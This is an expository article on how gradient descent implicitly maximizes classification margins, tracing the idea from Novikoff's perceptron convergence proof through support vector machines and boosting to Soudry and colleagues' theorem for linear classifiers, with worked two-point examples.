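# Implicit margin maximization by gradient descent, from the perceptron to neural networks

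## Margins, separable data and what gradient descent minimizes

Implicit margin maximization is a tendency of gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks and many simpler classifiers. When a classifier can fit its training data without error, infinitely many settings of its weights usually do so. On the common training objectives, gradient descent moves toward settings that keep every training example far from the boundary between the classes, although the objective contains no term for that distance. Researchers call this kind of tendency implicit bias or implicit regularization, in contrast to explicit regularization, which is a penalty added to the objective. The tendency has been proved for linear classifiers, while the theorems for neural networks are weaker and require more conditions.

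Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, traces the idea of this distance, the margin, to Novikoff's 1962 analysis of the perceptron, an early learning rule. Maximizing the margin later became the explicit goal of support vector machines. More recently, researchers became interested in margins that were not part of the objective because of a puzzle about neural networks.

### Why the question arose

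Classical learning theory guarantees that a classifier will do about as well on new data as on its training data if the class of functions it was chosen from is small enough relative to the number of examples. Modern networks belong to classes so large that this guarantee gives no useful bound on their error on new data.

In *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) trained increasingly wide networks with one hidden layer on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), without explicit regularization. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to bring the training error to zero. The error on new images kept falling as they added more units, although these could not improve the fit and, on the classical view, should have made that error worse. It also kept falling in a variant where five percent of the labels were random. They suggested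 that the optimizer was finding solutions of low complexity, perhaps of low norm, but admitted that they did not know the right measure of complexity.

Two years later, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, sharpened the puzzle by training standard networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels. A small Inception network with about 1.65 million weights, trained without regularization, memorized the random training labels with 100% accuracy but scored 9.78% on the test set, which is about chance for ten classes. Trained on the true labels, again without regularization, the same network also reached 100% training accuracy but classified 85.75% of the test images correctly. Two explicit regularizers, random cropping of the images and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), together raised test accuracy by only about three points,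 to 89.05%.

The two experiments show that the size of the network and the penalties in its objective leave most of the good performance unexplained. This makes the training algorithm a reasonable place to look next, though neither experiment singles out the margin. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, then showed that gradient descent maximizes the margin in the simplest case. Researchers still dispute how much of the original puzzle this resolves. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, argue that explanations based on the "simplicity" of the chosen solution, including its low norm, lack a theorem connecting that property to success on new data.

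### The margin of a linear classifier

In binary classification, each training example has an input vector x and a label y, which is +1 or −1. A linear classifier has a weight vector w and predicts the sign of w·x. Its prediction is correct exactly when y(w·x), called the example's margin, is positive. Since the label only appears multiplied by the input, we can define z = yx and write the margin as w·z. The data are separable if some w gives every example a positive margin.

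The classifier here has no intercept, so its boundary passes through the origin. Appending a constant 1 to every input restores the intercept, but as Soudry and colleagues point out, the intercept then counts toward the norm of w, so the largest-margin solution differs slightly from that of a standard support vector machine.

Doubling w doubles every margin and changes no prediction, so raw margins cannot rank classifiers. The normalized margin can:

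γ(w) = min_i (w·z_i) / ‖w‖

The quantity γ(w) is the smallest margin over the training set, divided by the length of w. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, show that when w has length 1, the distance from a point x to the boundary is |w·x|. For a classifier that separates the data, γ(w) is therefore the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example, and moving every example by less than that distance produces no errors. Multiplying all the data by ten also multiplies the margin by ten, so a margin is meaningful only relative to the size of the examples.

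A dataset of two points is enough to see most of what follows:

z1 = (1, 2), z2 = (1, −1)

For example, the data could consist of a positive example at (1, 2) and a negative one at (−1, 1), which becomes (1, −1) when multiplied by its label of −1. A weight vector w = (w1, w2) separates the data when w1 + 2w2 > 0 and w1 − w2 > 0. These conditions hold for every direction strictly between about 27 degrees below the positive horizontal axis and 45 degrees above it.

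| Weights w | Margin on z1 | Margin on z2 | Length of w | Normalized margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 4 | 1 | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| (3, −1) | 1 | 4 | 3.16 | 0.32 |

All four rows classify both points correctly. Tilting w upward from the horizontal brings the boundary closer to z2, and tilting it downward brings the boundary closer to z1.

### The hard-margin problem

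Finding the direction with the largest γ(w) looks awkward, because the objective is a minimum divided by a norm. A change of scale turns it into something standard. Sutherland (2025), in *Implicit Regularization and Margins*, goes through the steps. Since γ does not depend on the length of w, nothing is lost by considering only those w whose smallest margin is exactly 1. For them γ(w) = 1/‖w‖, so the largest normalized margin belongs to the shortest vector. The condition "smallest margin equal to 1" can also relax to "every margin at least 1", because a vector whose margins all exceed 1 could shrink a little and still satisfy the constraints. What remains is the hard-margin problem:

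minimize ½‖w‖² subject to w·z_i ≥ 1 for every i

The factor ½ is there only to simplify the derivatives. The problem has a unique solution, ŵ, and the largest normalized margin is 1/‖ŵ‖. The direction of ŵ is the max-margin direction.

How does one recognize ŵ? For constrained problems the usual test is the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend the method of Lagrange multipliers to inequalities. Here they require a number α_i ≥ 0 for each example, its dual weight, such that

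w = Σ_i α_i z_i, w·z_i ≥ 1, and α_i (w·z_i − 1) = 0 for every i

The solution w satisfies the constraints and is a sum of the examples with nonnegative weights, where any example whose margin is above 1 gets weight zero. Only the examples nearest the boundary, called the support vectors, can contribute to w, so removing all the others would not change the solution.

For a convex problem like this one the conditions are sufficient as well as necessary, and Sutherland gives a short direct proof of sufficiency. Suppose w meets the conditions and v is any other vector whose margins are all at least 1. Then

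w·v = Σ_i α_i (z_i·v) ≥ Σ_i α_i = Σ_i α_i (z_i·w) = ‖w‖²

The middle equality holds because α_i is zero wherever the margin of w differs from 1. But w·v is at most ‖w‖‖v‖, so ‖v‖ ≥ ‖w‖, and w is the shortest.

For the two points the solution is ŵ = (1, 0). Both margins equal 1, so both points are support vectors, and the dual weights must satisfy α1(1, 2) + α2(1, −1) = (1, 0). The second coordinate gives α2 = 2α1 and the first gives α1 + α2 = 1, so α1 = 1/3 and α2 = 2/3. Adding one third of the first constraint to two thirds of the second cancels the terms in v2 and leaves v1 ≥ 1, so no vector that satisfies both constraints can be shorter than 1.

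### Losses that have no minimum

Gradient descent knows nothing of this problem. It works on a loss, a function that measures how badly the classifier is doing. The number of errors would be the obvious choice, but that count is neither smooth nor convex, and, as Wu (2025), in *GD converges to max-margin solutions*, notes, practitioners minimize a smoother substitute. Two common ones are functions of the margin u of an example:

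exponential loss: exp(−u); logistic loss: log(1 + exp(−u))

The total loss L(w) is the sum of the losses on the training examples. The exponential loss exp(−u) and the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−u)) differ substantially for misclassified examples but are nearly equal for examples with large margins. At u = 5, they are 0.00674 and 0.00672. Losses that decay like exp(−u), up to constants, have an exponential tail. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for more than two classes, generalizes the logistic loss and also has an exponential tail.

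On separable data such a loss has no minimizer, because it is positive at every finite w but can be made arbitrarily close to zero. If w separates the data, multiplying w by a growing constant c sends every margin to infinity and the loss to zero. On the two points, the exponential loss is 2exp(−c) along c(1, 0) and exp(−4c) + exp(−c) along c(2, 1). Both go to zero, as does the loss along every other separating direction, so minimizing the loss does not determine a classifier.

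Soudry and colleagues prove the stronger result that the gradient is never zero either. If u is any separating vector, its inner product with the gradient of L is a sum of terms, each the slope of the loss (always negative) times u·z_i (always positive), so the sum is negative and the gradient cannot be zero. Gradient descent with a small enough step size still drives the gradient toward zero on a smooth loss of this kind, which can only happen if every margin, and with it the length of w, goes to infinity. With squared loss, by contrast, when linear regression has many perfect fits, gradient descent from the origin converges to the shortest one, which is finite. Because cross-entropy has no minimum on separable data, Neyshabur and colleagues altered it to be exactly zero at large margins so that they could say their networks had reached a global minimum.

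Since the predictions of a linear classifier depend only on the direction w/‖w‖, the sensible question is whether that direction converges while the length grows without bound, and if so, to what. There is a hint in the loss. Among vectors of length 10, the one along (1, 0) has an exponential loss of about 0.00009 on the two points, and the one along (2, 1) has about 0.011. At a fixed length, then, the larger normalized margin wins easily. It is only a hint, because gradient descent does not hold the length fixed and search over directions. It takes local steps:

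w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L(w(t))

Here η is the step size. For the exponential loss the step equals η Σ_i exp(−w·z_i) z_i, so each example's weight in the step shrinks exponentially as its margin grows. Starting from w = 0, both points have equal weight and the first step is η(2, 1). This direction separates the data, but its normalized margin is 0.45, less than half the maximum. Any theorem about margin maximization has to show that the normalized margin approaches its maximum over later steps.

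Many of the proofs analyze gradient flow instead of gradient descent. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights follow dw/dt = −∇L(w). Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, says this is because gradient flow is easier to analyze. The choice can also affect which models a theorem covers. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove their results for gradient flow on networks with kinks in their output, but need smooth networks for gradient descent with finite steps.

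### Homogeneous networks

For a neural network with weights θ and output Φ(θ; x), the margin of an example is yΦ(θ; x). The label has to stay outside this time, since flipping the sign of the input need not flip the sign of the output. What carries over from the linear case is a rule about scale. A network is homogeneous of degree L if, for every c > 0,

Φ(cθ; x) = c^L Φ(θ; x)

A linear classifier has degree 1. The standard nonlinear example is a two-layer network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones by zero:

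Φ(θ; x) = Σ_h v_h max(0, u_h·x)

Doubling all the weights doubles each hidden unit's output and the weight v_h that multiplies it, so the network's output quadruples. For example, with a single hidden unit, u = (1, 1), v = 3 and the input (2, 1), the output is 3 × 3 = 9. With u = (2, 2) and v = 6, it is 6 × 6 = 36. The degree is therefore 2. In general, the degree of a ReLU network without bias terms equals its number of layers.

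The normalized margin of an L-homogeneous network is the smallest yΦ(θ; x) over the training set, divided by ‖θ‖^L so that it doesn't depend on the scale of the weights. Several proofs instead follow a smoothed margin, a differentiable approximation computed from the loss. As before, once the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights sends an exponential-tailed loss to zero, so only the direction of θ can converge.

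Unlike in the linear case, the normalized margin of a network is not a distance from the boundary, and Telgarsky knew of no reasonable geometric description of large-margin networks even in simple settings. The corresponding hard-margin problem, to minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yΦ(θ; x) ≥ 1 on every example, is also generally not convex, so the short proof above fails and a KKT point need not be a solution.

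Homogeneity also excludes many networks in use. Doubling all the parameters of the two-layer network quadruples its output, but a bias added at the output would only double, so the network would no longer be homogeneous. Biases in the first hidden layer preserve homogeneity. Skip connections, which carry a signal past one or more layers, add together terms of different degrees, and Vardi listed residual networks, which use them, among the cases not yet well understood in theory. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends part of the theory to nearly homogeneous networks, using a margin corrected for the departure from exact scaling. The result applies only after training has brought the loss low enough relative to that departure.

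## The perceptron convergence proof and the rise of large-margin learning

The margin first mattered in the analysis of a learning rule that has no exponential-tailed loss and stops as soon as it makes no errors. The perceptron rule goes through the training examples repeatedly, one at a time, and changes the weights only when they fail to classify the current example correctly:

if w·z_i ≤ 0, replace w with w + z_i; otherwise leave w unchanged

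The perceptron convergence theorem guarantees that the corrections end whenever the data are separable. This is not obvious, because a correction on example i raises that example's margin by ‖z_i‖² but can lower the margins of other examples.

The rule comes from the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, who meant the perceptron as a model of the brain. Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, described networks in which sensory units feed a layer of "association units" through fixed connections, and the association units feed a response unit through adjustable ones. Because only the last layer learns, the perceptron in the convergence theorem is a linear classifier whose inputs are the association units' activities.

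Rosenblatt also explained why corrections should depend on errors. Suppose the weights change at every presentation, whether or not the response was right. A positive stimulus activates units 1 and 3, a negative one activates units 2 and 3, and the positive one appears ten times as often. After eleven presentations the weights are (10, −1, 9). The negative stimulus now produces a signal of −1 + 9 = 8, which has the wrong sign, and more training in the same proportions makes it worse.

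### The theorem and its proof

Novikoff (1963), in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, called the perceptron convergence theorem "one of the most often re-proved results in the field" and hoped to give a proof short enough that nobody would need another. The report is the written version of a talk from April 1962, so the result is usually dated 1962.

Novikoff assumes that some vector u satisfies u·z_i > θ for every example, where θ is a fixed positive number. (Novikoff calls this vector y, but here y is the label.) The weights can start anywhere, and every example keeps reappearing. The update rule is slightly stricter than the one above because it adds z_i whenever w·z_i ≤ θ, even if the example is already on the correct side. Novikoff proves that the weights stop changing after finitely many corrections, and every margin then exceeds θ.

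For the proof, ignore all the steps at which nothing changes, and let w_n be the weights after n corrections. Since w_n is w_0 plus n examples, and each of these has an inner product with u above θ,

w_n·u > w_0·u + nθ

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, so ‖w_n‖ is at least (w_0·u + nθ)/‖u‖. The squared length of the weights therefore eventually grows at least in proportion to n².

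The other half of the argument uses the fact that the rule corrects only examples with small margins. If the nth correction adds z, then

‖w_n‖² = ‖w_{n−1}‖² + 2w_{n−1}·z + ‖z‖² ≤ ‖w_{n−1}‖² + 2θ + R²

where R is the length of the longest example. Adding up these inequalities gives ‖w_n‖² ≤ ‖w_0‖² + n(2θ + R²), which grows only in proportion to n. A quantity cannot grow at least quadratically and at most linearly forever, so the corrections must end.

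Novikoff stopped there, without solving for n. If the weights start at zero, the two inequalities combine to n²θ²/‖u‖² < n(2θ + R²), or

n < (R² + 2θ)‖u‖²/θ²

The modern form follows from choosing u well. Any vector that meets the assumption will do, so let u point in the max-margin direction and be just long enough for its smallest margin to exceed θ. Then θ/‖u‖ is, up to an arbitrarily small error, the largest normalized margin γ, and the bound becomes (R² + 2θ)/γ². In the ordinary perceptron rule the threshold for making a correction is zero, which leaves

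number of corrections ≤ R²/γ²

Freund and Schapire (1999) prove this version in *Large Margin Classification Using the Perceptron Algorithm*. They assume that u is a unit vector with a margin of at least γ on every example, and they update w only on errors. Each correction adds at least γ to w·u and at most R² to ‖w‖². After n corrections, therefore, nγ ≤ w_n·u ≤ ‖w_n‖ ≤ R√n. Dividing by γ√n and squaring gives n ≤ (R/γ)².

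Neither the number of examples nor the number of input features appears in the bound. Rescaling the data changes R and γ by the same factor, so the bound stays the same. This matches the behavior of the rule, which makes corrections at the same steps on the rescaled data if its weights start at zero.

### Two corrections on two points

For z1 = (1, 2) and z2 = (1, −1), the longest example has R² = 5 and the largest normalized margin is γ = 1, along u = (1, 0). The theorem therefore allows at most five corrections. Starting from zero and visiting z1 first, the rule makes two:

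| Corrections | Example added | Weights w | w·u | ‖w‖² | Upper limit on ‖w‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | z1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | z2 | (2, 1) | 2 | 5 | 10 |

After the first correction, the margin of z2 is 1 − 2 = −1, so the rule makes a second correction. This moves the weights to (2, 1), where the margins are 4 and 1, and the rule stops because both are positive. It finishes well inside the bound because the second correction does not lengthen the weights. The cross term 2w·z2 = −2 cancels ‖z2‖² = 2, whereas the proof allows the squared length to increase by 5.

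The normalized margin of (2, 1) is 1/√5, or about 0.447, while the largest possible is 1. The largest possible margin limits how long the perceptron takes, but the perceptron does not find the classifier that achieves it. The margin it finds can be much smaller still. Changing z2 to (1, −0.49) leaves the largest possible margin at 1. After the first correction, w = (1, 2) gives this point a margin of 1 − 0.98 = 0.02. Because that is positive, the perceptron stops, with a normalized margin of about 0.009.

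Novikoff observed that the perceptron, starting from zero, builds a solution of the form Σ k_i z_i, where k_i counts the corrections made on example i. By the KKT conditions for the hard-margin problem, the max-margin solution has the same form, but only support vectors may contribute to it. The perceptron has no mechanism to enforce this restriction. The weights (2, 1) include one copy of z1, even though its margin is four times the smallest. The max-margin direction needs z1 and z2 in the ratio 1 to 2, but the perceptron stopped at 1 to 1.

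### The continuous version

Novikoff also proved an analogue for a smooth curve w(t). Suppose that for some fixed vector u and positive numbers C and θ, the curve satisfies at every moment

(dw/dt)·u > C and (dw/dt)·w ≤ θ

Integrating the first inequality gives w(t)·u > w(0)·u + Ct. The second bounds half the rate of change of ‖w‖², so integrating it gives ‖w(t)‖² ≤ ‖w(0)‖² + 2θt. By Cauchy–Schwarz again, these two results cannot both hold for large t. If the curve starts at the origin, they can both hold only up to time 2θ‖u‖²/C².

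R² does not appear here because in the discrete proof it comes from the length of a single step. If each correction adds ηz_i instead of z_i, the same argument bounds the total "time" (the number of corrections times η) by (2θ + ηR²)/γ². The ηR² term vanishes as η goes to zero.

Gradient flow on the exponential loss satisfies only this theorem's condition on (dw/dt)·w. For N examples with margins m_i, that product is Σ m_i exp(−m_i), which is never more than N/e. But (dw/dt)·u shrinks along with the loss, so no positive C bounds it from below for all time. Novikoff pointed out that requiring this product to be positive at every moment is weaker than requiring it to stay above a fixed positive number. This difference allows gradient flow to continue forever after the last error is gone, whereas a perceptron stops updating at that point.

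### Earlier proofs and the relaxation method

Novikoff described the first proofs as "somewhat cloudy statements" that had led some people to doubt the theorem, and later ones as crisp but longer than necessary. Rosenblatt conceded that the first published treatment was not rigorous, and said the proof in his book draws on later versions by H. D. Block, R. D. Joseph, Harry Kesten and others. Freund and Schapire attribute the theorem to both Block and Novikoff because Block's 1962 proof is close to Novikoff's in time and content.

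Rosenblatt's proof tracks how much correction each stimulus has received, while Novikoff's tracks the weights themselves. For N examples and a start from zero, Rosenblatt's proof bounds the number of steps by NR²/α, where α is the smallest value of ‖Σ x_i z_i‖² over nonnegative coefficients x_i whose squares sum to 1. Since α lies between γ² and Nγ², this bound is never better than Novikoff's R²/γ² and can be N times as large. On the two points, α is about 1.70 and the bound is about 5.9, compared with 5 for Novikoff's. α therefore already depends on the quantity later called the margin, but also on the number of examples. Rosenblatt considered the bound a poor estimate of the actual number of steps.

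A similar procedure had existed since 1954 in work on systems of linear inequalities. After finishing his proof, Novikoff learned that Shmuel Agmon had studied several correction rules of this kind, though none identical to the perceptron's, and had shown that they generally converge at a geometric rate. *The Relaxation Method for Linear Inequalities* (Motzkin and Schoenberg, 1954), a companion paper to Agmon's, describes the method. Each inequality confines the solution to one side of a plane. Each step uses the inequality whose permitted side is farthest from the current point. The point moves perpendicular to that inequality's plane, toward the permitted side, by λ times its distance from the plane, where λ is between 0 and 2. This brings it closer to every solution.

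Agmon proved that the relaxation method either stops at a solution or converges to a point on the boundary of the solution set. For the inequalities w·z_i ≥ 0, the smallest margin at a boundary point is zero, and the limit can be the useless solution w = 0. Motzkin and Schoenberg showed that with λ = 2, when each step reflects the point across the plane, the method stops after finitely many steps if the solution set has full dimension. Like the perceptron, the relaxation method finds a solution, but not necessarily one with a large margin.

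The perceptron moves by a fixed multiple of the example instead of by a multiple of the distance, but the idea of approaching every solution at once nearly carries over. Let u again have length 1 and margins of at least γ, and consider the distant solution (R²/γ)u. When the perceptron corrects an error, the squared distance from w to this point changes by

2w·z − 2(R²/γ)u·z + ‖z‖² ≤ 0 − 2R² + R² = −R²

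The squared distance starts at R⁴/γ² and cannot become negative, so there are at most R²/γ² corrections. This is the same bound without Cauchy–Schwarz.

### From a count of mistakes to a test error

The mistake bound applies only to the training data, but a symmetry argument turns it into a bound on errors on new data. Freund and Schapire credit the result for the fully trained perceptron to a 1974 book by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis.

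We draw m + 1 examples independently from the same source and assume they are separable. We train the perceptron on m of them until it stops, then test it on the one left out. We compare this with training on all m + 1 examples in the same order. If the full run never makes a correction on the left-out example, both runs make the same corrections and end with the same weights. The full run ends with every example classified correctly, including the left-out one, so the test succeeds. The test can therefore fail only for examples that triggered a correction in the full run, and there are at most R²/γ² of those.

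Since the examples are interchangeable, the one left out is equally likely to be any of the m + 1. Therefore

expected test error ≤ E[R²/γ²]/(m + 1)

where E denotes the average over random draws of the m + 1 examples. If R = 1 and the margin is always at least 0.1, for example, there are at most 100 corrections, and a perceptron trained on 9,999 examples has an expected error of at most 1%. The number of input features plays no role. A caveat is that γ is the margin of the whole sample, and adding examples can only reduce it.

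Freund and Schapire derive a similar bound for a single pass through the data. Their method picks a random stopping point, from before the first example to after the mth, and uses the weights at that point to classify a new example. The probability of an error is at most the expected number of mistakes in a pass through m + 1 examples, divided by m + 1. Their "voted perceptron" replaces the random choice with a vote among all the weight vectors that occurred during training, each weighted by the number of examples for which it stayed in use, which doubles the bound. They also bound the number of mistakes on data that are not separable. For any unit vector u and any target margin γ > 0, the number of mistakes in one pass is at most (R + D)²/γ², where D² is the sum of the squared amounts by which the examples' margins under u fall short of γ.

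The γ in these bounds measures how well the best linear classifier separates the data. A large γ therefore gives the perceptron a better bound even if the perceptron's own margin is 0.009. According to Freund and Schapire, Vapnik's bound for the classifier that actually maximizes the margin is very similar, but it uses certain support vectors in place of the examples that triggered corrections and measures R from a better-chosen center. These bounds alone give little reason to prefer the max-margin classifier. Bounds that depend on the margin of the chosen classifier came later.

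In Freund and Schapire's experiments on handwritten digits, the voted perceptron performed almost as well as the max-margin classifier and needed much less computation. The theory was also a poor guide to how long to train. More passes mean more mistakes and a weaker bound, yet the voted perceptron continued to improve after the first pass, and Freund and Schapire had no theoretical explanation for this.

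### Making the margin the goal

Since the 1960s, Vapnik and colleagues in Moscow had been studying the optimal hyperplane, their name for the separating plane farthest from the training examples. Finding this plane is called the hard-margin problem. Physicists in the West came to the same problem independently through their interest in memory.

In *Learning algorithms with optimal stability in neural networks*, Krauth and Mézard (1987) studied networks of N neurons with values +1 or −1. Each neuron repeatedly updates its value to the sign of a weighted sum of the others' values. The network stores a pattern if this rule leaves the pattern unchanged. For each neuron, storing a set of patterns is a linear classification problem, because the weighted sum times the neuron's correct value must be positive for every pattern. They call the smallest of these products the stability, which is a margin.

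A useful memory should also recover a pattern from a damaged copy. If no weight is larger than 1/√N, each wrong bit changes the weighted sum by at most 2/√N, so a network with stability Δ corrects up to about Δ√N/2 wrong bits in a single step. Stability acts as a margin here, and a larger one tolerates more errors. Krauth and Mézard therefore proposed choosing the weights with the largest stability. They called this a "poor man's version" of their real aim, which was to maximize the set of starting points that eventually lead to a pattern. They left it to future simulations to check whether greater stability enlarges that set.

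Their method for the Euclidean norm was a modified perceptron with two changes. It makes corrections until every margin exceeds a positive threshold, as in Novikoff's version, and it always corrects the example with the smallest margin. The threshold alone already gives a guarantee. When the rule stops, having started from zero, every margin exceeds θ, so the normalized margin exceeds θ/‖w_n‖. Novikoff's two inequalities imply ‖w_n‖ ≥ nγ and ‖w_n‖² ≤ n(2θ + R²), and dividing the second by the first gives ‖w_n‖ ≤ (2θ + R²)/γ. Hence

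normalized margin > γ · θ/(2θ + R²)

The guaranteed margin is zero at θ = 0 and a third of the maximum at θ = R², and it approaches half the maximum as θ grows.

Always choosing the example with the smallest margin improves the limit from half the maximum margin to the full maximum margin. To see why, let û be the unit vector in the max-margin direction and write the weights as w = aû + k, with k perpendicular to û. At least one support vector s must have k·s ≤ 0. Otherwise, tilting û slightly toward k would increase the margins of all the support vectors, and û would not be optimal. The chosen example z has the smallest margin, so w·z ≤ w·s. Since û·z ≥ û·s, it follows that k·z ≤ k·s ≤ 0.

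Each correction therefore adds at most R² to ‖k‖², just as in the original proof, so after n corrections ‖k‖ ≤ R√n. Since a is at least nγ, the ratio of the part of w in the wrong direction to the part in the right direction, ‖k‖/a, is at most R/(γ√n). This bound shrinks as n grows, so with a high enough threshold the rule gets as close as desired to the max-margin direction.

On the two points the effect looks like this:

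| Threshold θ | Corrections | Final weights | Normalized margin | Guaranteed by the threshold alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | (2, 1) | 0.447 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | (5, 1) | 0.784 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 11 | (11, 1) | 0.905 | 0.39 |
| 99 | 101 | (101, 1) | 0.990 | 0.49 |

The thresholds in the table happen to miss the optimum, but with θ = 1 the rule stops at (3, 0), which is exactly optimal. The shortfall in the table shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/θ. Krauth and Mézard saw the same rate in their simulations but could only prove a rate of 1/√θ.

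The inequality ‖w_n‖ ≥ nγ also gives an upper bound on γ, ‖w_n‖/n, which anyone can compute during training without knowing the best classifier. In the last row, this bound means that no direction has a normalized margin above 1.00005. Krauth and Mézard used upper and lower bounds of this kind to estimate the best stability for random patterns, and their results agreed with a theoretical calculation by the physicist Elizabeth Gardner.

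They also solved the problem with a limit on the largest individual weight instead of the Euclidean norm, which turns it into a linear program and can change which solution has the largest margin. With 40 random patterns and 80 inputs per neuron, the linear program typically guaranteed one-step recovery from at least 3.3 wrong bits, compared with 1.7 for the modified perceptron. The linear program did better because the guarantee depends on the largest weight, which it limits directly.

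The modified rule is much closer than the original perceptron to gradient descent on an exponential-tailed loss. Gradient descent also keeps updating the weights after the last error, and the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate its steps. Krauth and Mézard, however, designed their rule to maximize the margin.

### Support vector machines and boosting

Other methods for computing the max-margin classifier followed, including Anlauf and Biehl's AdaTron in 1989. According to Freund and Schapire, it provably converges to the right solution in the limit. *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, which Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vapnik published in 1992, made large margins popular in machine learning. They combined the optimal hyperplane with kernel functions, which Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer had applied to perceptron-like rules in 1964.

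A kernel lets a linear classifier handle data that no plane can separate. The method maps each input to a much longer list of features, such as all products of pairs of coordinates, in which a plane may separate the classes. Computing with such long vectors would be slow, but the max-margin solution is a weighted sum of training examples, so training and prediction need only inner products between pairs of examples. For many useful feature maps, a simple formula gives these inner products directly. For instance, (1 + x·x′)² is the inner product of two vectors that contain all the coordinates and their pairwise products, suitably scaled. The perceptron's weights are also a sum of examples, so Freund and Schapire could use the same kernels in their experiments.

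Kernels made the margin more important. In a space with thousands or millions of features, many planes separate the data, and a guarantee that depends on the number of features is useless. Freund and Schapire wrote that Vapnik's bound was significant because it depended on the margin, or on the number of support vectors, and not on the dimension. In 1995 Corinna Cortes and Vapnik extended the method to data with errors by allowing some examples to violate the margin with a penalty, and the name "support vector machine" came into common use. Training required solving a large quadratic program with one constraint per training example, and much of the practical research of the 1990s went into doing this efficiently.

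The margin turned out to matter for boosting, which was not designed around it. A boosting algorithm builds a classifier from many weak ones, such as small decision trees. In each round, the most common version, AdaBoost, trains a new weak classifier on the same data, with more weight on the examples that the previous ones got wrong, and adds it to a weighted vote. Test error often kept falling as rounds were added, although researchers had expected too many rounds to cause overfitting because each one makes the combined classifier more complicated. In one experiment on recognizing printed letters, the training error reached zero after five rounds, but the test error fell from 8.4% at that point to 3.1% after 1,000 rounds.

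*Boosting the Margin*, a 1998 paper by Robert Schapire, Yoav Freund, Peter Bartlett and Wee Sun Lee, proposed an explanation. It defined an example's margin as the share of the vote for the correct label minus the share for the wrong one. This is the margin of a linear classifier whose inputs are the weak classifiers' predictions, divided by the sum of the vote weights instead of their Euclidean length. Additional rounds made the votes on the training examples more decisive even after the training error had reached zero. The paper also proved a bound on the test error that depends on how many training examples have small margins, the number of examples and the complexity of the weak classifiers, but not on the number of rounds.

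AdaBoost increases margins even though it has no term for them. Around the same time, several researchers showed that it reduces the exponential loss by changing the weight of one weak classifier at a time. AdaBoost was therefore an early example of the margin growth that researchers later found in gradient descent. The 1998 paper did not prove that the margins grow to the largest possible value. Telgarsky proved this in 2013 for boosting with suitably shortened steps.

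## Linear classifiers: the proof by tracking the weight vector

Unlike AdaBoost, gradient descent changes all the weights at once, and its limit maximizes the margin relative to their Euclidean length. Soudry and colleagues proved this by guessing the path of the weights and showing that the true path stays close to the guess. For separable data and an exponential-tailed loss, they found that

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

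Here t is the number of steps, log is the natural logarithm, and ŵ is the solution of the hard-margin problem. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset and grows no faster than log log t for the others. Since log t grows faster than the remainder in both cases, w(t)/‖w(t)‖ converges to the max-margin direction.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem needs four assumptions:

- The data are separable.
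- The loss ℓ(u) is positive and decreases strictly to zero as the margin u grows. Its slope also goes to zero there, but not as u goes to −∞. The slope changes at a rate of at most β, a property called β-smoothness.
- For large u, the negative slope −ℓ′(u) lies between (1 − exp(−μ₋u))exp(−u) and (1 + exp(−μ₊u))exp(−u), for some positive constants μ₋ and μ₊. Rescaling the data and the step size takes care of any other constants in the tail.
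- The step size η is fixed and less than 2/(βσ²), where σ is the largest factor by which the matrix of examples can stretch a vector (its largest singular value).

The weights can start anywhere, and the loss need not be convex. The logistic loss has β = 1/4, and the two points (1, 2) and (1, −1) have σ² ≈ 5.3, so any step size below about 1.5 qualifies. The exponential loss is not β-smooth for any β, because its slope steepens without limit at negative margins. Soudry and colleagues cover it by requiring η < 1/L(w(0)), which is enough if no example has norm greater than 1.

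Later work relaxed several of these conditions. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) lists extensions to arbitrarily large step sizes, stochastic gradient descent, momentum and non-separable data.

### Why the limit should be the max-margin direction

If the loss is β-smooth and the step size is small enough, each step lowers the loss by at least a fixed multiple of ‖∇L‖². The loss cannot fall below zero, so the values of ‖∇L‖² have a finite sum and the gradient goes to zero. On separable data the gradient is never zero at a finite w, so the length of w and every margin go to infinity, and the loss goes to zero.

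Now suppose that the direction of the weights converges to some w∞, and write w(t) = g(t)w∞ + ρ(t), where g(t) goes to infinity and ρ(t) is much smaller. For the exponential loss, the negative gradient is

−∇L(w) = Σ_i exp(−g(t) w∞·z_i) exp(−ρ(t)·z_i) z_i

As g grows, the examples with the smallest w∞·z_i, which are those nearest the decision boundary, dominate this sum. If one example has w∞·z = 1 and another has w∞·z = 2, then at g = 10 the first factor is about 22,000 times larger for the nearer example. In the limit, each step is therefore a sum of the nearest examples with nonnegative coefficients. The weight vector is the starting point plus all the steps, and the starting point becomes negligible, so w∞ is also such a sum.

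We rescale w∞ so that its smallest margin is 1. The rescaled vector satisfies every constraint of the hard-margin problem, and it is a nonnegative combination of the examples whose constraints hold with equality. These are the KKT conditions, which are sufficient for optimality because the problem is convex, so the rescaled vector is ŵ.

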